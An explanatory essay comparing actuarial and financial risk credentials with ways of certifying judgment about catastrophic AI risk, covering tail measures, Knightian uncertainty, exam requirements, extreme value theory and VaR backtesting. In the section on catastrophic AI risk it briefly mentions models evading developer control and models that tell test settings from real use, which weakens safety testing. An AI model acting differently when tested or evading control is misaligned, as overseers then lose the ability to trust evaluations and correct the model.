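# Actuarial and Financial Risk Credentials as Models for Certifying Judgment about Catastrophic AI Risk

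## Why is judgment about rare disasters hard to certify?

Actuarial and financial risk credentials are qualifications that professional bodies award to people whose job is to estimate losses. Actuaries estimate the probability and cost of future events, mainly for insurers and pension funds. Financial risk managers do related work in banks and investment firms, and many hold the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) credential from the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP). Much of the work in both fields concerns ordinary losses, such as car accidents and late loan payments, which happen every week. The harder part is tail risk, the risk of very unlikely and very large losses. One such loss can bankrupt an insurer even if it priced its ordinary business well.

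Companies that develop advanced AI also have to make decisions about rare, extreme events, including harms that have never happened and could kill a great many people. Whether actuaries or financial risk managers offer those companies a usable model depends first on what a credential can show about a person's judgment of very rare events.

### Measuring the tail

Banks describe the tail with two standard measures. Value at risk (VaR) is the level that losses will stay within over a stated period, with a stated probability. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses that exceed that level. Both definitions agree with those in the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, a chapter of the international standards for bank supervision.

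Suppose an insurer could list 1,000 equally likely versions of next year. In 990 of them it loses at most $10 million, in eight it loses $20 million, and in two it loses $500 million. Its one-year VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, because losses stay within that figure in 99% of the versions. Its expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in the ten worst versions, (8 × 20 + 2 × 500) / 10, or $116 million. If the two largest losses were ten times larger, at $5 billion each, VaR would stay at $10 million, but expected shortfall would rise to $1,016 million.

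The Basel Committee (2016) replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its capital rules for banks' trading, citing the need to capture tail risk. In the 2008 financial crisis, many banks had lost far more than their VaR figures.

Expected shortfall is the more informative number, but it is harder to estimate. Someone has to know that the worst losses occur in two of 1,000 possible versions of the year, not ten, and that they cost $500 million, not $5 billion. Loss data, the records of how often a kind of harm has happened and what it cost, can supply these figures for common losses. Such records are sparse or nonexistent for the worst losses, so estimates of expected shortfall rest largely on judgment.

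### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of this gap in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which separated three ways of arriving at a probability. A person can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a fair die without throwing it. The chance of a fire can't be calculated that way, but an insurer can count how many buildings burn. The insurer can't predict which building will burn next, but the losses across thousands of buildings become a fairly steady cost. Knight also used the example of champagne makers, who always lose some bottles to bursting. Since the proportion hardly changes, they treat the breakage as an expense like wages.

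The third way is an estimate. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to make a large addition to a factory. The manufacturer can work through the figures, but there are too few similar decisions to calculate a success rate. People in this position still form an opinion, and usually also judge how far to trust it. They may express that trust as a fraction. In Knight's view, the fraction has only the form of a probability, because it isn't based on a count of cases.

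Knight used "risk" for measurable chances and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones. Later writers use "tail risk" and "catastrophic risk" for both, so readers have to work out each time whether a stated probability comes from a count or an opinion. Decision theorists now often use "ambiguity" for situations in which the probability itself is unknown or disputed. The standard illustration uses two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an undisclosed mix. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, even when they have no reason to think either colour is more likely to come from the second.

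Knight saw many gradations between a well-classified fire risk and a unique exercise of judgment, because no two buildings are exactly alike and hardly any decision is wholly without precedent. Knight also saw that one can group a single person's judgments across all sorts of events, instead of grouping similar events. This second method bears directly on credentials. Employers use it constantly when they assess a manager's judgment by how earlier predictions turned out, usually within a particular field, and set jobs and salaries accordingly.

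Judgment about tail risk is hard to certify because a professional body cannot simply look up what its members predicted and certify those who were right.

### Thirty quiet years

The method fails for rare disasters because a career is too short to test estimates of their probability. Suppose an expert tells a company that a disaster is a 1-in-200-year event, meaning it has a 0.5% chance of happening in any one year. If that probability is constant and the years are independent, the chance of 30 years without the disaster is (1 − 1/200)^30, or about 86%.

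If the expert understated the danger fourfold and the true rate was 1 in 50, the chance of 30 quiet years would still be (1 − 1/50)^30, or about 55%, compared with 86% if the expert was right. The spotless career therefore favours the expert's estimate over the 1 in 50 rate by a factor of only about 1.6 (0.86 / 0.55). An employer who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be about 61% confident in the expert's figure after the 30 years. It would take nearly 200 quiet years to raise the factor to 20.

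A disaster would not settle the matter either. If exactly one occurs in the 30 years, the evidence favours the 1-in-50 rate over the 1-in-200 rate by a factor of about 2.6. A professional body might decide to expel every member who estimated 1 in 200 and then saw a disaster in that period. It would expel about 14% of the members who gave that estimate even if they were right, and would keep 55% of them if the true rate was 1 in 50. The record is even weaker evidence for rarer events. Thirty years without a disaster favour a rate of 1 in 1,000 over one ten times higher, 1 in 100, by a factor of only 1.3.

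Adding more experts does not make judgment easier to test if they all watched the same danger, because a hundred advisers who worked through the same 30 quiet years have only one such record among them. It helps more to test each person on many unrelated dangers. If someone puts the annual chance of each of ten unrelated hazards at 1 in 200, and all ten stay quiet for 30 years, that record is about 95 times more likely if the estimates are right than if the true rate for each is 1 in 50. A motor insurer can find out fairly quickly whether its prices are right because it can group many cases, as Knight described, but someone who judges a single shared catastrophe has no other cases to group with it.

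Banks have far more data than this, and their supervisors still struggle to tell accurate risk models from inaccurate ones. To backtest a model, a bank compares its daily value at risk (VaR) with its actual gains and losses over about 250 trading days. A day counts as an exception if the loss exceeds the VaR, and an accurate 99% model should produce two or three exceptions a year. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists the error rates for every possible cut-off. If supervisors rejected all models with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models. They would also accept 12.8% of models that cover only 97% of days, and 43.9% of those that cover 98%.

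The Committee concluded that no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so it sorts results into three zones. Up to four exceptions cause little concern. Five to nine could come from either a good model or a bad one, so before taking action the supervisor is to encourage the bank to supply more information about its model. An accurate model would almost never produce ten or more. The test checks a loss that should occur every few months. With only one observation a year, collecting the same 250 observations would take 250 years.

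Promoting advisers on their records may also reward those who underestimate danger. An adviser who correctly puts the danger at 1 in 50 will probably recommend more spending on protection than a colleague who puts it at 1 in 200. In 55% of careers the disaster never comes, so the extra spending looks wasteful and the colleague appears to have had better judgment.

### What professions offer instead

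Because results come too late or not at all, professions mostly check how a person works. They combine several methods, though not every profession uses all of them.

Candidates first establish examined knowledge by passing a professional body's exams, which typically takes actuaries years. An examiner can test in an afternoon whether a candidate can calculate expected shortfall or understands why 30 years without a disaster prove so little. Candidates usually also complete a period of supervised experience, during or after the exams, because exam questions come with clean data and a stated problem, unlike client work.

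Standards of practice govern the work of qualified members. In the United States, an actuarial standard of practice is a binding rule on how an actuary must carry out and document a kind of work. A reviewer can use the standard and the actuary's documentation to check whether the actuary chose assumptions carefully and disclosed the weak ones, even if events have not yet tested the estimate. A code of conduct adds duties such as honesty and refusing work beyond one's competence. To enforce both, the professional body can investigate, reprimand, suspend or expel its members.

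Finally, law or regulation sometimes creates a reserved role, a task that only a qualified person may perform. Many insurers must name an appointed actuary to sign a formal opinion on their reserves (the money set aside for future claims) or their solvency, though anyone may do the underlying calculations.

Certifying someone can mean granting a voluntary credential or a licence. A voluntary credential, such as the FRM, is a private body's statement that the holder met its requirements. A bank may prefer candidates who hold the FRM, but people without it can lawfully manage risk. A licence is legal permission to practise, and practising without one is an offence, as it is for surgeons in most countries. Actuarial work falls between the two where the law lets anyone do most of it but reserves particular opinions for qualified people.

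Someone who loses a voluntary credential loses a title and may lose some job offers, but can keep working, whereas losing a licence, or the right to sign a reserved opinion, ends their ability to do that work. A professional body's threat of discipline is therefore stronger when the law requires the qualification. But licensing also keeps people out, and a government that licenses a field before anyone knows what good practice looks like may exclude the wrong people.

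This whole system assumes that sound methods lead to better estimates. Insurers can easily defend that assumption for fire or motor insurance because they have compared methods with results over very large numbers of cases. Under Knight's uncertainty, the assumption is much harder to test, as is a track record, because there are so few cases. A candidate can therefore learn the accepted method perfectly and still make the same errors as everyone else who learned it.

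### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, or worse. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime, or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition has no upper limit, so it covers events ranging from the scale of a bad industrial accident to one that kills millions.

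The same law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing these risks. They must review their assessments and the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company, and they must set up internal governance to ensure this happens. The law does not require any qualifications of the people who make the assessments or the directors above them. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

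A board in this position has little evidence to work from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisers were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks. Products in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust quantitative assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

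A board also cannot take much comfort from clean safety test results. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, and note that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. As with the 30 quiet years, a pass is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would pass the tests nearly as often as a safe one.

Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the same survey found no established mechanism for validating that decision before a model's release. Directors who cannot check the decision may reasonably want a way to check the person who makes it, and some assurance that they themselves can follow the reasoning. They may also have a legal motive, because California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts good-faith statements that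 were reasonable under the circumstances. A director who relied on a qualified assessor would presumably find it easier to show that a statement was reasonable. An undemanding credential might serve that purpose about as well as a rigorous one, so a board's wish for a credential is not enough reason to expect a rigorous one.

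## What must an actuary learn and prove before signing an opinion?

In the United States, an actuary who signs an opinion on a property insurer's reserves has typically passed about ten exams and has spent at least three years working under someone already qualified to sign. Two societies run most of the exams. The Society of Actuaries (SOA) has its roots in life insurance and pensions, while the Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS) trains most of the actuaries who work on property and liability insurance. Both award two ranks, Associate and then Fellow. The SOA reorganised its Fellowship in autumn 2025.

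### From the first exam to Fellowship

The candidate would probably begin with Exam P, a computer-based test of probability. The Society of Actuaries (SOA) measures the difficulty of each question and fixes the pass mark in advance, so it doesn't have to fail a set share of candidates. In May 2026, candidates needed to answer about 71% of the questions correctly, and 873 of 1,952 (44.7%) passed (SOA, *May 2026 Examination Results*, 2026).

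Five more exams lead to Associateship. The Society of Actuaries' *Let the SOA be your guide* lists financial mathematics, the fundamentals of actuarial mathematics, statistics for risk modelling, predictive analytics, and one of two advanced mathematics exams. Candidates choose between ASTAM, on short-term insurance such as motor and property cover, and ALTAM, on life insurance and similar long-term contracts. Candidates also need credit for university-level courses in economics, accounting and finance, and mathematical statistics. They complete several online modules, a take-home assessment and a course on professional conduct.

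For Fellowship, the Society of Actuaries (SOA) requires four technical courses, each with its own exam, bringing the total to ten exams. At least two of the four courses must form a sequence in a single field. Two further courses cover decision-making, communication and admission to Fellowship. A candidate who wants to sign for a property insurer would naturally choose the four courses in general insurance, the SOA's name for property and liability business. According to the SOA's *Transition Rules and Timing*, the first covers pricing and reserving, the second regulation and financial reporting, the third advanced topics including catastrophe modelling, and the fourth the US rules for signing an opinion.

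Most people take the exams alongside a full-time job. The Society of Actuaries' *Earning Actuarial Credentials* gives three to five years as the usual time to Associateship and six to ten years to Fellowship. Low pass rates explain much of this. Someone with a 45% chance at every attempt would need about 22 attempts, on average, to pass ten exams. The Society of Actuaries' *November 2025 Examination Results* (2026) show that pass rates in the first exams for the new Fellowship courses ran from 35.1% in asset liability management to 66.1% in the first general insurance course. Only 11 people sat the exam for the course that includes catastrophe modelling, and five passed.

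The Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS) route is about as long. Candidates take the same kind of introductory exams in probability and financial mathematics, then two in statistics and a series on insurance pricing, reserving, regulation and finance. The society's *Validation by Educational Experience* also lists an exam and a project in predictive analytics, compulsory for new Associates since January 2026. In its older *Travel Time Report*, the 25th percentile for time from first exam to Fellowship was just under seven years, so about three quarters of candidates took longer.

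Pass rates on Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS) exams vary a good deal. The *Summary of CAS Examination Statistics* (2026) shows the pass rate on Exam 7, one of three at Fellowship level, falling from 57.1% to 23.7% over its four most recent sittings. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the exam became harder or the candidates were less well prepared, which is a reason not to read too much into any single pass rate.

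In Britain, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) also examines candidates at several levels on the way to Fellowship, and it requires them to record their work experience to qualify. For SOA candidates, experience is covered by the rules that apply after the exams. The IFoA's *Enterprise Risk Management (SP9) Syllabus 2024* (2023) describes its specialist exam in risk management. CAS members who want a credential in that field take the same exam.

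### Losses above a threshold

Two parts of the mathematics bear directly on tail risk, and both appear in ASTAM. The first is extreme value theory.

If an actuary fits a single curve to all of an insurer's claims, the many small claims largely determine its shape, though the few large ones may determine whether the insurer survives. Extreme value theory avoids this by setting aside every loss below a high threshold, u, and modelling only the excess, meaning the amount by which a loss passes u. Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that, for a very wide range of loss distributions, the excesses come closer and closer to one family of curves as the threshold rises. This family is the generalised Pareto distribution. For a loss that has passed u, the probability that it does so by more than y is

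(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, β, stretches or shrinks the curve. The shape, ξ, controls how quickly the probability falls as losses get very large. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential curve e^(−y/β), and huge losses are very rare. When ξ is positive, the probability falls much more slowly, and once ξ reaches 1 the average excess is infinite.

An actuary can gauge the shape by calculating the average excess at several thresholds. For an exponential distribution, the average excess is the same at every threshold. For a generalised Pareto distribution with ξ between 0 and 1, it rises in a straight line as the threshold rises, with a slope of ξ/(1 − ξ).

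The Society of Actuaries' *Advanced Short-Term Actuarial Mathematics Exam* (2026) included a table of 2,500 losses totaling 5,125,000. Candidates had to calculate the average excess over 6,000 and explain what it implied about the tail. The 170 losses above 6,000 totaled 1,914,000, so their average excess was (1,914,000 − 170 × 6,000) / 170, or about 5,259. From the same table, the average excess over 4,000 is about 4,390, and the average of all the losses is 2,050. The average excess rises with the threshold, which indicates a heavy tail.

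One can go further than the exam question and estimate ξ. The average excess rises from 4,390 to 5,259 as the threshold rises by 2,000, a slope of about 0.43, which implies a ξ of about 0.3. An actuary would normally fit the curve to the individual losses rather than to two averages, but this rough estimate is enough to show how much ξ matters. With ξ at 0.3, the chance that a loss exceeds 50,000 is about 1 in 2,400. It would be about 1 in 63,000 with ξ at 0 and about 1 in 1,300 with ξ at 0.5, even though all three curves have the same average excess over 6,000.

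So the theory gives actuaries a principled way to extend a curve beyond their largest loss, but the answer is very sensitive to a number they can only estimate from large losses. Here they had 170 large losses. With none, they could not estimate ξ or β. They also have to assume that future losses will come from the same distribution as past ones, and the theorem does not justify that assumption.

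*Advanced Short-Term Actuarial Mathematics Exam* (2025), the Society of Actuaries' syllabus for ASTAM, places this material in a topic worth 8–18% of the marks. A candidate who chooses ALTAM instead can skip it.

### How much weight to give the data

The second part is credibility, the weight an actuary gives to observed data as against a prior estimate. ASTAM devotes 12–20% of its marks to it. In the model named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, the new estimate is

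Z × (average of the data) + (1 − Z) × (prior estimate), where Z = n/(n + K)

Here n is the number of years of data, and K is the ratio of two variances. The numerator measures how much a single insured risk varies by chance from year to year, and the denominator measures how much the true averages differ between risks. If chance variation is large, a few years of data are weak evidence about a particular risk, so K is high and Z is low.

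Suppose an insurer expects annual losses of $10 million from a client before seeing any of the client's own data, and K is 45. Five years of records (n = 5) then get a weight, Z, of 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. If losses averaged $4 million over those years, the estimate drops only to $9.4 million. The client would need 45 years of records for them to count for half of the estimate. With no records, Z is 0 and the estimate is just the prior, $10 million.

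The same arithmetic applies to the expert with 30 years without a disaster. Suppose an actuary thinks the annual chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 200 or 1 in 50. The prior estimate is the average of the two, 1.25%. K is about 218, so those 30 years get a weight of about 12% and lower the estimate to 1.10%.

For motor insurance, an actuary can estimate both the prior and K from the records of thousands of other drivers, and ASTAM covers methods for doing so. When a danger has no comparable cases, the actuary has to choose both values without such records. The formula still produces a figure, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether the prior was chosen carefully. An examiner can easily test whether a candidate knows the formula, but it is much harder to test whether the candidate would choose a good prior.

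### The exam on enterprise risk

The SOA comes closer to testing that kind of judgment in CFE 101, its course on enterprise risk management, which means managing all of a firm's risks together. Candidates for the Chartered Enterprise Risk Analyst (CERA) credential must take this course, complete an online module and meet requirements from the earlier exams, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Chartered Enterprise Risk Analyst (CERA)*. More than twenty actuarial bodies around the world award the credential. As Casey explains in *Celebrating 15 Years of CERA*, external reviewers check that each body tests the required skills at the required level of difficulty. Signing a reserve opinion doesn't require CFE 101, and a candidate who had filled all four Fellowship places with general insurance would have to take it as an eleventh exam.

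The Society of Actuaries' (SOA) *CFE 101* syllabus (2025) covers the limitations of value at risk (VaR) and of tail value at risk, which is essentially another name for expected shortfall. It also covers stress tests, the ways a model can be wrong, emerging risks, and risks that are hard to quantify. Extreme value theory isn't among the listed outcomes. The SOA assigns several chapters of a textbook by Mary Hardy and David Saunders for the course, but assigns the chapter on extreme values only for ASTAM. Someone who took ALTAM instead could therefore earn the CERA without facing an exam question on extreme value theory.

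The Society of Actuaries' *Enterprise Risk Management Exam CFE 101* (March 2026) had five questions worth 50 points in total. In one, a bank's chief risk officer worried that VaR was hiding dangerous scenarios. Candidates calculated the bank's capital needs at the 99.5% level with both VaR and expected shortfall. They then learned that an analyst had found each of the four largest simulated losses to be €50 million too low.

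If the bank had simulated 1,000 scenarios, the worst 0.5% would be five scenarios. The correction would then raise expected shortfall by 4 × 50 / 5, or €40 million, and leave VaR unchanged. Candidates had to evaluate how the correction affected each measure and whether the bank should switch.

In another question, candidates took the role of chief risk officer at a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, which was considering expanding to a fictional island still recovering from a tsunami. They had to critique an analyst's proposal to plan for the two or three most likely scenarios and divide resources evenly among them. A good answer would presumably point out that the most dangerous scenario may not be among the most likely. At the end, candidates had to recommend whether the company should expand, and justify their answer.

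Calculations were worth 11.5 of the 50 points, and the rest went to written work such as examples, critiques and recommendations with reasons. If the pass mark in March was similar to the previous sitting's 29.37, a candidate could have passed on written answers alone. The Institute of Actuaries of Australia's *Enterprise Risk Management Subject Syllabus 2026* (2025) similarly allots half the marks to applying principles to a given situation and a quarter to deeper analysis that includes forming judgments and making recommendations.

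So actuarial exams test judgment in a limited sense. A grader can tell whether a recommendation fits the facts of the case and whether the reasons support it, but not whether the expansion would have worked out, because the island is fictional. The examiners also choose which facts to include and tell candidates which proposal to criticise, whereas at a real company the hard part may be noticing that there is a problem.

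The profession has known for some time that written exams don't suit everything. The Actuary's *Stages of Growth* (2016) traces how the SOA added online modules, projects and seminars to a system that had consisted almost entirely of exams. The SOA also lets approved university courses replace exams in some subjects, partly because short questions test those subjects poorly. The newer formats can be easier to pass. In summer 2026, 74.8% of candidates passed the CAS's predictive analytics project, a much higher share than on most of its exams.

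### Experience and standards

An actuary needs more than exam passes to sign an opinion. *Qualifications Integrity and You*, from the American Academy of Actuaries, explains that the US code of conduct forbids actuaries to take on work unless their education and experience qualify them for it. The Academy sets common rules for the US profession, and its *Qualification Standards for Actuaries Issuing Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2025) apply to members of all five US actuarial bodies who issue such statements in the United States.

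To meet the general standard, an actuary needs three years of responsible actuarial experience and 30 hours of continuing education a year, including at least three on professionalism and one on bias. Signing an opinion on a property insurer's reserves also requires three years of experience relevant to that kind of opinion, under the review of an actuary who was qualified to issue it, and 15 hours a year of education on directly relevant topics.

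The American Academy of Actuaries doesn't examine this experience. Actuaries decide for themselves whether they qualify, and they risk discipline if they get it wrong. The Academy's *Continuing Education Attestation* even lets members choose whether to show in its online directory that they have met the year's continuing education requirement. Although actuaries take years of closely supervised exams, the profession relies largely on self-assessment for the part of their training most likely to develop judgment.

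Once qualified, actuaries have to follow the actuarial standards of practice, which a separate board issues. Four of them matter most for rare and extreme losses:

- **Catastrophe modelling.** Actuaries often rely on simulations of storms or earthquakes that other specialists built. They must understand the basics of the model, decide whether it suits the task and satisfy themselves that someone has validated it properly.
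- **Credibility.** An actuary must choose a suitable method for weighting the data, and use professional judgment about which outside experience is relevant enough to combine with it.
- **Models in general.** An actuary must check that a model serves its intended purpose, take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of error, and disclose important limitations.
- **Communication.** A report must set out the data, methods and assumptions clearly enough for another actuary in the same field to assess whether the work was reasonable.

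None of the four prescribes the number an actuary should reach. The actuary chooses the assumptions and must document them well enough for someone else to question that choice later. For dangers with little data, that reviewer would also need to know what a well-supported prior looks like.

### The signed opinion

A statement of actuarial opinion is a signed professional opinion, for example on whether an insurer's reserves are reasonable. A federal regulation on Medicare supplement insurance, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statement of actuarial opinion*, defines the term more narrowly. Under that definition, the actuary declares that the assumptions behind an expected loss ratio (the share of premiums expected to go to claims) are appropriate and reasonable. The actuary must take into account "actual policy experience, if any", and so can sign before any experience exists.

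For property insurers, the main rules come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate. An insurer's board names an appointed actuary, who gives an opinion on the reserves with each annual financial statement and reports to the board every year. The actuary can reach one of five conclusions:

- The reserves are reasonable.
- They are inadequate, because they fall below the lowest amount the actuary considers reasonable.
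- They are excessive, because they are above the highest such amount.
- The opinion is qualified. The actuary can't give an opinion on certain items, often because nobody can reasonably estimate them, but finds the rest reasonable.
- The actuary gives no opinion, because the data, analysis or assumptions are too deficient to support one.

Suppose the actuary's best estimate is $100 million, and any figure from $90 million to $115 million would be reasonable. An insurer that holds $92 million in reserves gets the same favourable opinion as one that holds $110 million. The actuary must therefore also state how large a shortfall would be material, and discuss whether there is a significant risk that claims will exceed the reserves by that much. Regulators get a confidential summary that compares the insurer's reserves with the actuary's estimates.

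The NAIC also makes it harder for an insurer to drop an actuary quietly, a protection that a voluntary credential doesn't give its holder. If the board replaces the appointed actuary, the insurer must tell the regulator within five business days and, soon afterwards, disclose any significant disagreements with the actuary from the previous two years.

*Fellowship Education Changes*, by Pribe and Anway, reports that by 2019 regulators at the NAIC had spent about two years evaluating the SOA's general insurance curriculum to decide whether SOA Fellows could sign these opinions. The SOA held off revising the curriculum in the meantime. A professional body that wants a reserved role for its members may have to let a regulator inspect what it teaches.

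The best-known actuarial opinion in property insurance, the one on reserves, covers extreme losses only in part. Reserves are for claims from events that have already happened, including claims nobody has reported yet. Reserves set at the end of December contain nothing for a hurricane that may strike the following September. Insurers hold capital and buy reinsurance for that, and the opinion doesn't certify that either is sufficient. Appointed actuaries at life insurers have to look further ahead, because they test whether assets will cover promises that may run for decades.

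### Do exam results predict good estimates?

The SOA and the CAS publish how many candidates pass, but those figures don't connect a candidate's results with the accuracy of the reserves that person later approved. A low pass rate is evidence that an exam is selective, and people who pass surely know more actuarial mathematics than people who fail, but this doesn't show that they make better estimates on the job.

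For property reserves, a researcher could try to test whether actuaries who passed their exams at the first attempt sign off on more accurate reserves. Most claims settle within a few years, so the researcher could compare each year's reserves with what the insurer eventually paid. The comparison would be imperfect because management decides how much to hold and the actuary only gives an opinion on it. There would also be few people who never passed to compare with, since they can't normally sign. Still, the claims data exist, and a large enough sample might separate good estimators from lucky ones.

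An actuary's estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss offers no such opportunity, because a career's results barely test it.

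## What does the Financial Risk Manager credential certify?

The Financial Risk Manager (FRM) credential certifies that its holder has passed two multiple-choice exams and worked two years in a job involving financial risk. An actuary needs far more than that to sign an opinion on an insurer's reserves. But every FRM candidate studies tail risk and learns about some models that banks can check against daily results.

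### Two exams and two years of work

The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) sets no educational or professional requirements for registering for the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) exam. According to GARP's *FRM FAQs*, Part I has 100 questions on the tools of risk measurement, and Part II has 80 on how to apply them. Candidates can take both parts on the same day in August, but GARP grades Part II only for those who pass Part I. In a survey, people who took the exam in May 2015 reported preparing for about 240 hours on average. One in ten spent less than 100 hours, and 14% spent more than 400.

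In November 2025, 47% of candidates passed Part I and 50% passed Part II, according to GARP's *FRM Program and Exams*. The Part I rate is typical, but the Part II rate is low. GARP's *FRM® Historical Pass Rates* (2024), which goes back to 2010, lists rates from 39% to 53% for Part I and from 50% to 63% for Part II. If a candidate's chance of passing at every attempt matched the November 2025 rates, they would need about four attempts, on average, to pass both parts. The same calculation gave 22 attempts for ten actuarial exams.

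Candidates can complete the two years of work before or after the exams. GARP accepts any full-time job, including jobs in trading, audit and consulting, if identifying, measuring, monitoring or managing risk is a meaningful part of it. Its stated conditions don't include supervision by someone already qualified, which the rules for signing a US reserve opinion require.

GARP strongly encourages continuing education after certification but doesn't require it, according to its *FRM Certification*. Someone who qualified in 2005 may therefore never have studied what the exam now covers about the 2008 crisis.

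### From 108 candidates to 100,000 holders

GARP was founded in 1996, when value at risk (VaR) was still new to most companies. J.P. Morgan had published its method for calculating VaR in 1994. From the end of 1997, supervisors let banks use their own VaR models to set the capital they held against trading losses, so banks needed people who understood these models.

The first FRM exam, in 1997, had 108 registered candidates. Ten years later there were 10,135, and firms such as KPMG and Morgan Stanley were asking applicants for senior risk jobs to hold the credential, according to GARP's *Double digit record growth reaffirms the global recognition and acceptance* (2007). Many who registered never sat the exam. Contributors to a candidates' forum thread, *How many passed the FRM 2006 exam.....pass rates for FRM 2007*, counted 2,994 passes among the 6,742 people who sat it in 2007, and 13,675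 FRM holders worldwide after that exam.

Registrations for the Financial Risk Manager exam rose 70% in 2009, to 23,391, according to GARP's *Global Association of Risk Professionals Announces 100,000th Registrant for FRM Exam* (2010). GARP had expected them to fall as banks cut jobs in the financial crisis. Its chief executive, Richard Apostolik, told Ginnis (2023), in *The Evolution of Risk Management*, that people wanted to prove their skills to employers and that the course was taking in the lessons of the crisis as it unfolded. More than 100,000 people have now earned the credential. This growth is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether holders had judged the risks better than their colleagues.

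### What candidates learn about the tail

GARP's *FRM Learning Objectives 2025* (2025) lists what candidates must be able to do after each reading. In Part I, they must be able to calculate value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall, and explain why VaR is not a "coherent" measure of risk. One condition for coherence is that the measured risk of two portfolios combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

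VaR can break this condition. Suppose a bank has made two unrelated loans, each with a 0.8% chance of losing $10 million. The 99% VaR of each loan is zero, because each has a 99.2% chance of losing nothing. But the chance that at least one loan fails is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%, so their combined VaR is $10 million. A bank that limited each trading desk by its VaR could keep this risk out of its reports by giving the loans to different desks. Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of cases, is $8 million for each loan and about $10.1 million for both together.

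Part II includes extreme value theory and the generalised Pareto distribution, so every FRM candidate has to study a subject that actuaries can skip, though not as deeply as the actuaries who do study it. GARP advises candidates to find the formulas they need by looking for the words "calculate", "compute" and "derive" in the objectives. The objectives for extreme value theory contain none of those words and only require candidates to explain, describe, compare and discuss. The actuaries' ASTAM exam included calculations on the subject.

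FRM candidates must also be able to describe stress tests and reverse stress tests. In a stress test, a bank calculates what it would lose in a chosen scenario, such as a sudden rise in interest rates. In a reverse stress test, the bank starts with a loss big enough to ruin it and looks for events that could cause that loss. Neither test requires a probability, so both are useful for dangers with little loss data. Candidates must also be able to describe how scenarios can help when data are scarce. A multiple-choice question can test whether they recognise a dangerous scenario in a list, but not whether they would have thought of it.

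### Checking a model against 250 days

Candidates also learn to backtest VaR models. An accurate 99% model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. Assuming that the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. An accurate model has an 8% chance of no exceptions in a year and an 89% chance of four or fewer. Its chance of ten or more, where the Basel Committee's worst zone begins, is about 1 in 4,000.

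The test is good at catching very inaccurate models. If losses exceed the VaR on 5% of days, the bank should expect 12.5 exceptions, and its chance of having four or fewer is below 0.5%. Failing also costs the bank money because it must hold more capital. The original Basel rules normally set a bank's trading capital at three times its average VaR, and ten exceptions raised the multiple to four.

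For a 1-in-200-year loss, a bank would have to wait 500 years to expect the same 2.5 exceptions. Measuring losses daily instead of yearly wouldn't shorten the wait, because it wouldn't make such losses more frequent.

A bank has good reason to doubt that a model that is right about ordinary bad days is also right about extreme ones. In Derivatives Strategy's *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996), Taleb, then an options trader, described a trader who makes a dollar every day and once in a while loses $1,000. If the chance of the big loss is 1 in 1,000 each day, the trade loses a tenth of a cent a day on average, but the trader has a 78% chance of getting through a whole year without a loss.

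The 99% VaR of this trade is zero, and that figure is correct. The bank would also pass its backtest practically every year, even in a year when the trader lost $1,000, because the test counts how often losses exceed the VaR, regardless of their size, and that loss would be only one exception.

### Does VaR mislead its users?

The interview with Taleb began a dispute that continued into 1997. Taleb called VaR charlatanism, the finance professor Philippe Jorion defended it, and Taleb published a reply. Jorion's list of publications (2018) includes a 1997 textbook on VaR and two editions of the *Financial Risk Manager Handbook*. FRM candidates still learn backtesting from a later edition of the textbook.

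Jorion and Taleb agreed on a good deal. Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, had warned that VaR figures contain estimation error, while calling VaR indispensable. In the simple case where a bank's daily results follow a bell curve, a 99% VaR read directly from 250 days of results will usually be within about 20% of the true value. If the bank assumes the bell curve and estimates only its width, the margin shrinks to about 9%. A figure that accurate is very useful to a manager. Taleb (1997) wrote in *Against Value-at-Risk* that Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, whereas he himself wanted to suspend it.

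Taleb's first objection was that markets don't follow a bell curve. If they did, a one-day loss of seven standard deviations would occur about once in three billion years of trading. Taleb reported frequent moves of at least that size in portfolios of 75 securities, even when markets were quiet. Risk managers can answer this by using curves with heavier tails, as FRM candidates learn to do. But Taleb doubted that any curve would stay accurate for long, because people adapt to the last crisis, so the next one takes a different form.

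The other objections concerned how people would behave once they had the number:

- A bank that trusts its VaR will take larger positions than it would with no figure at all. Taleb compared VaR to a faulty altimeter, which is worse than none because a pilot without one looks out of the window.
- Traders who receive a share of their gains but pay nothing for their losses will look for positions whose risk the VaR model understates.
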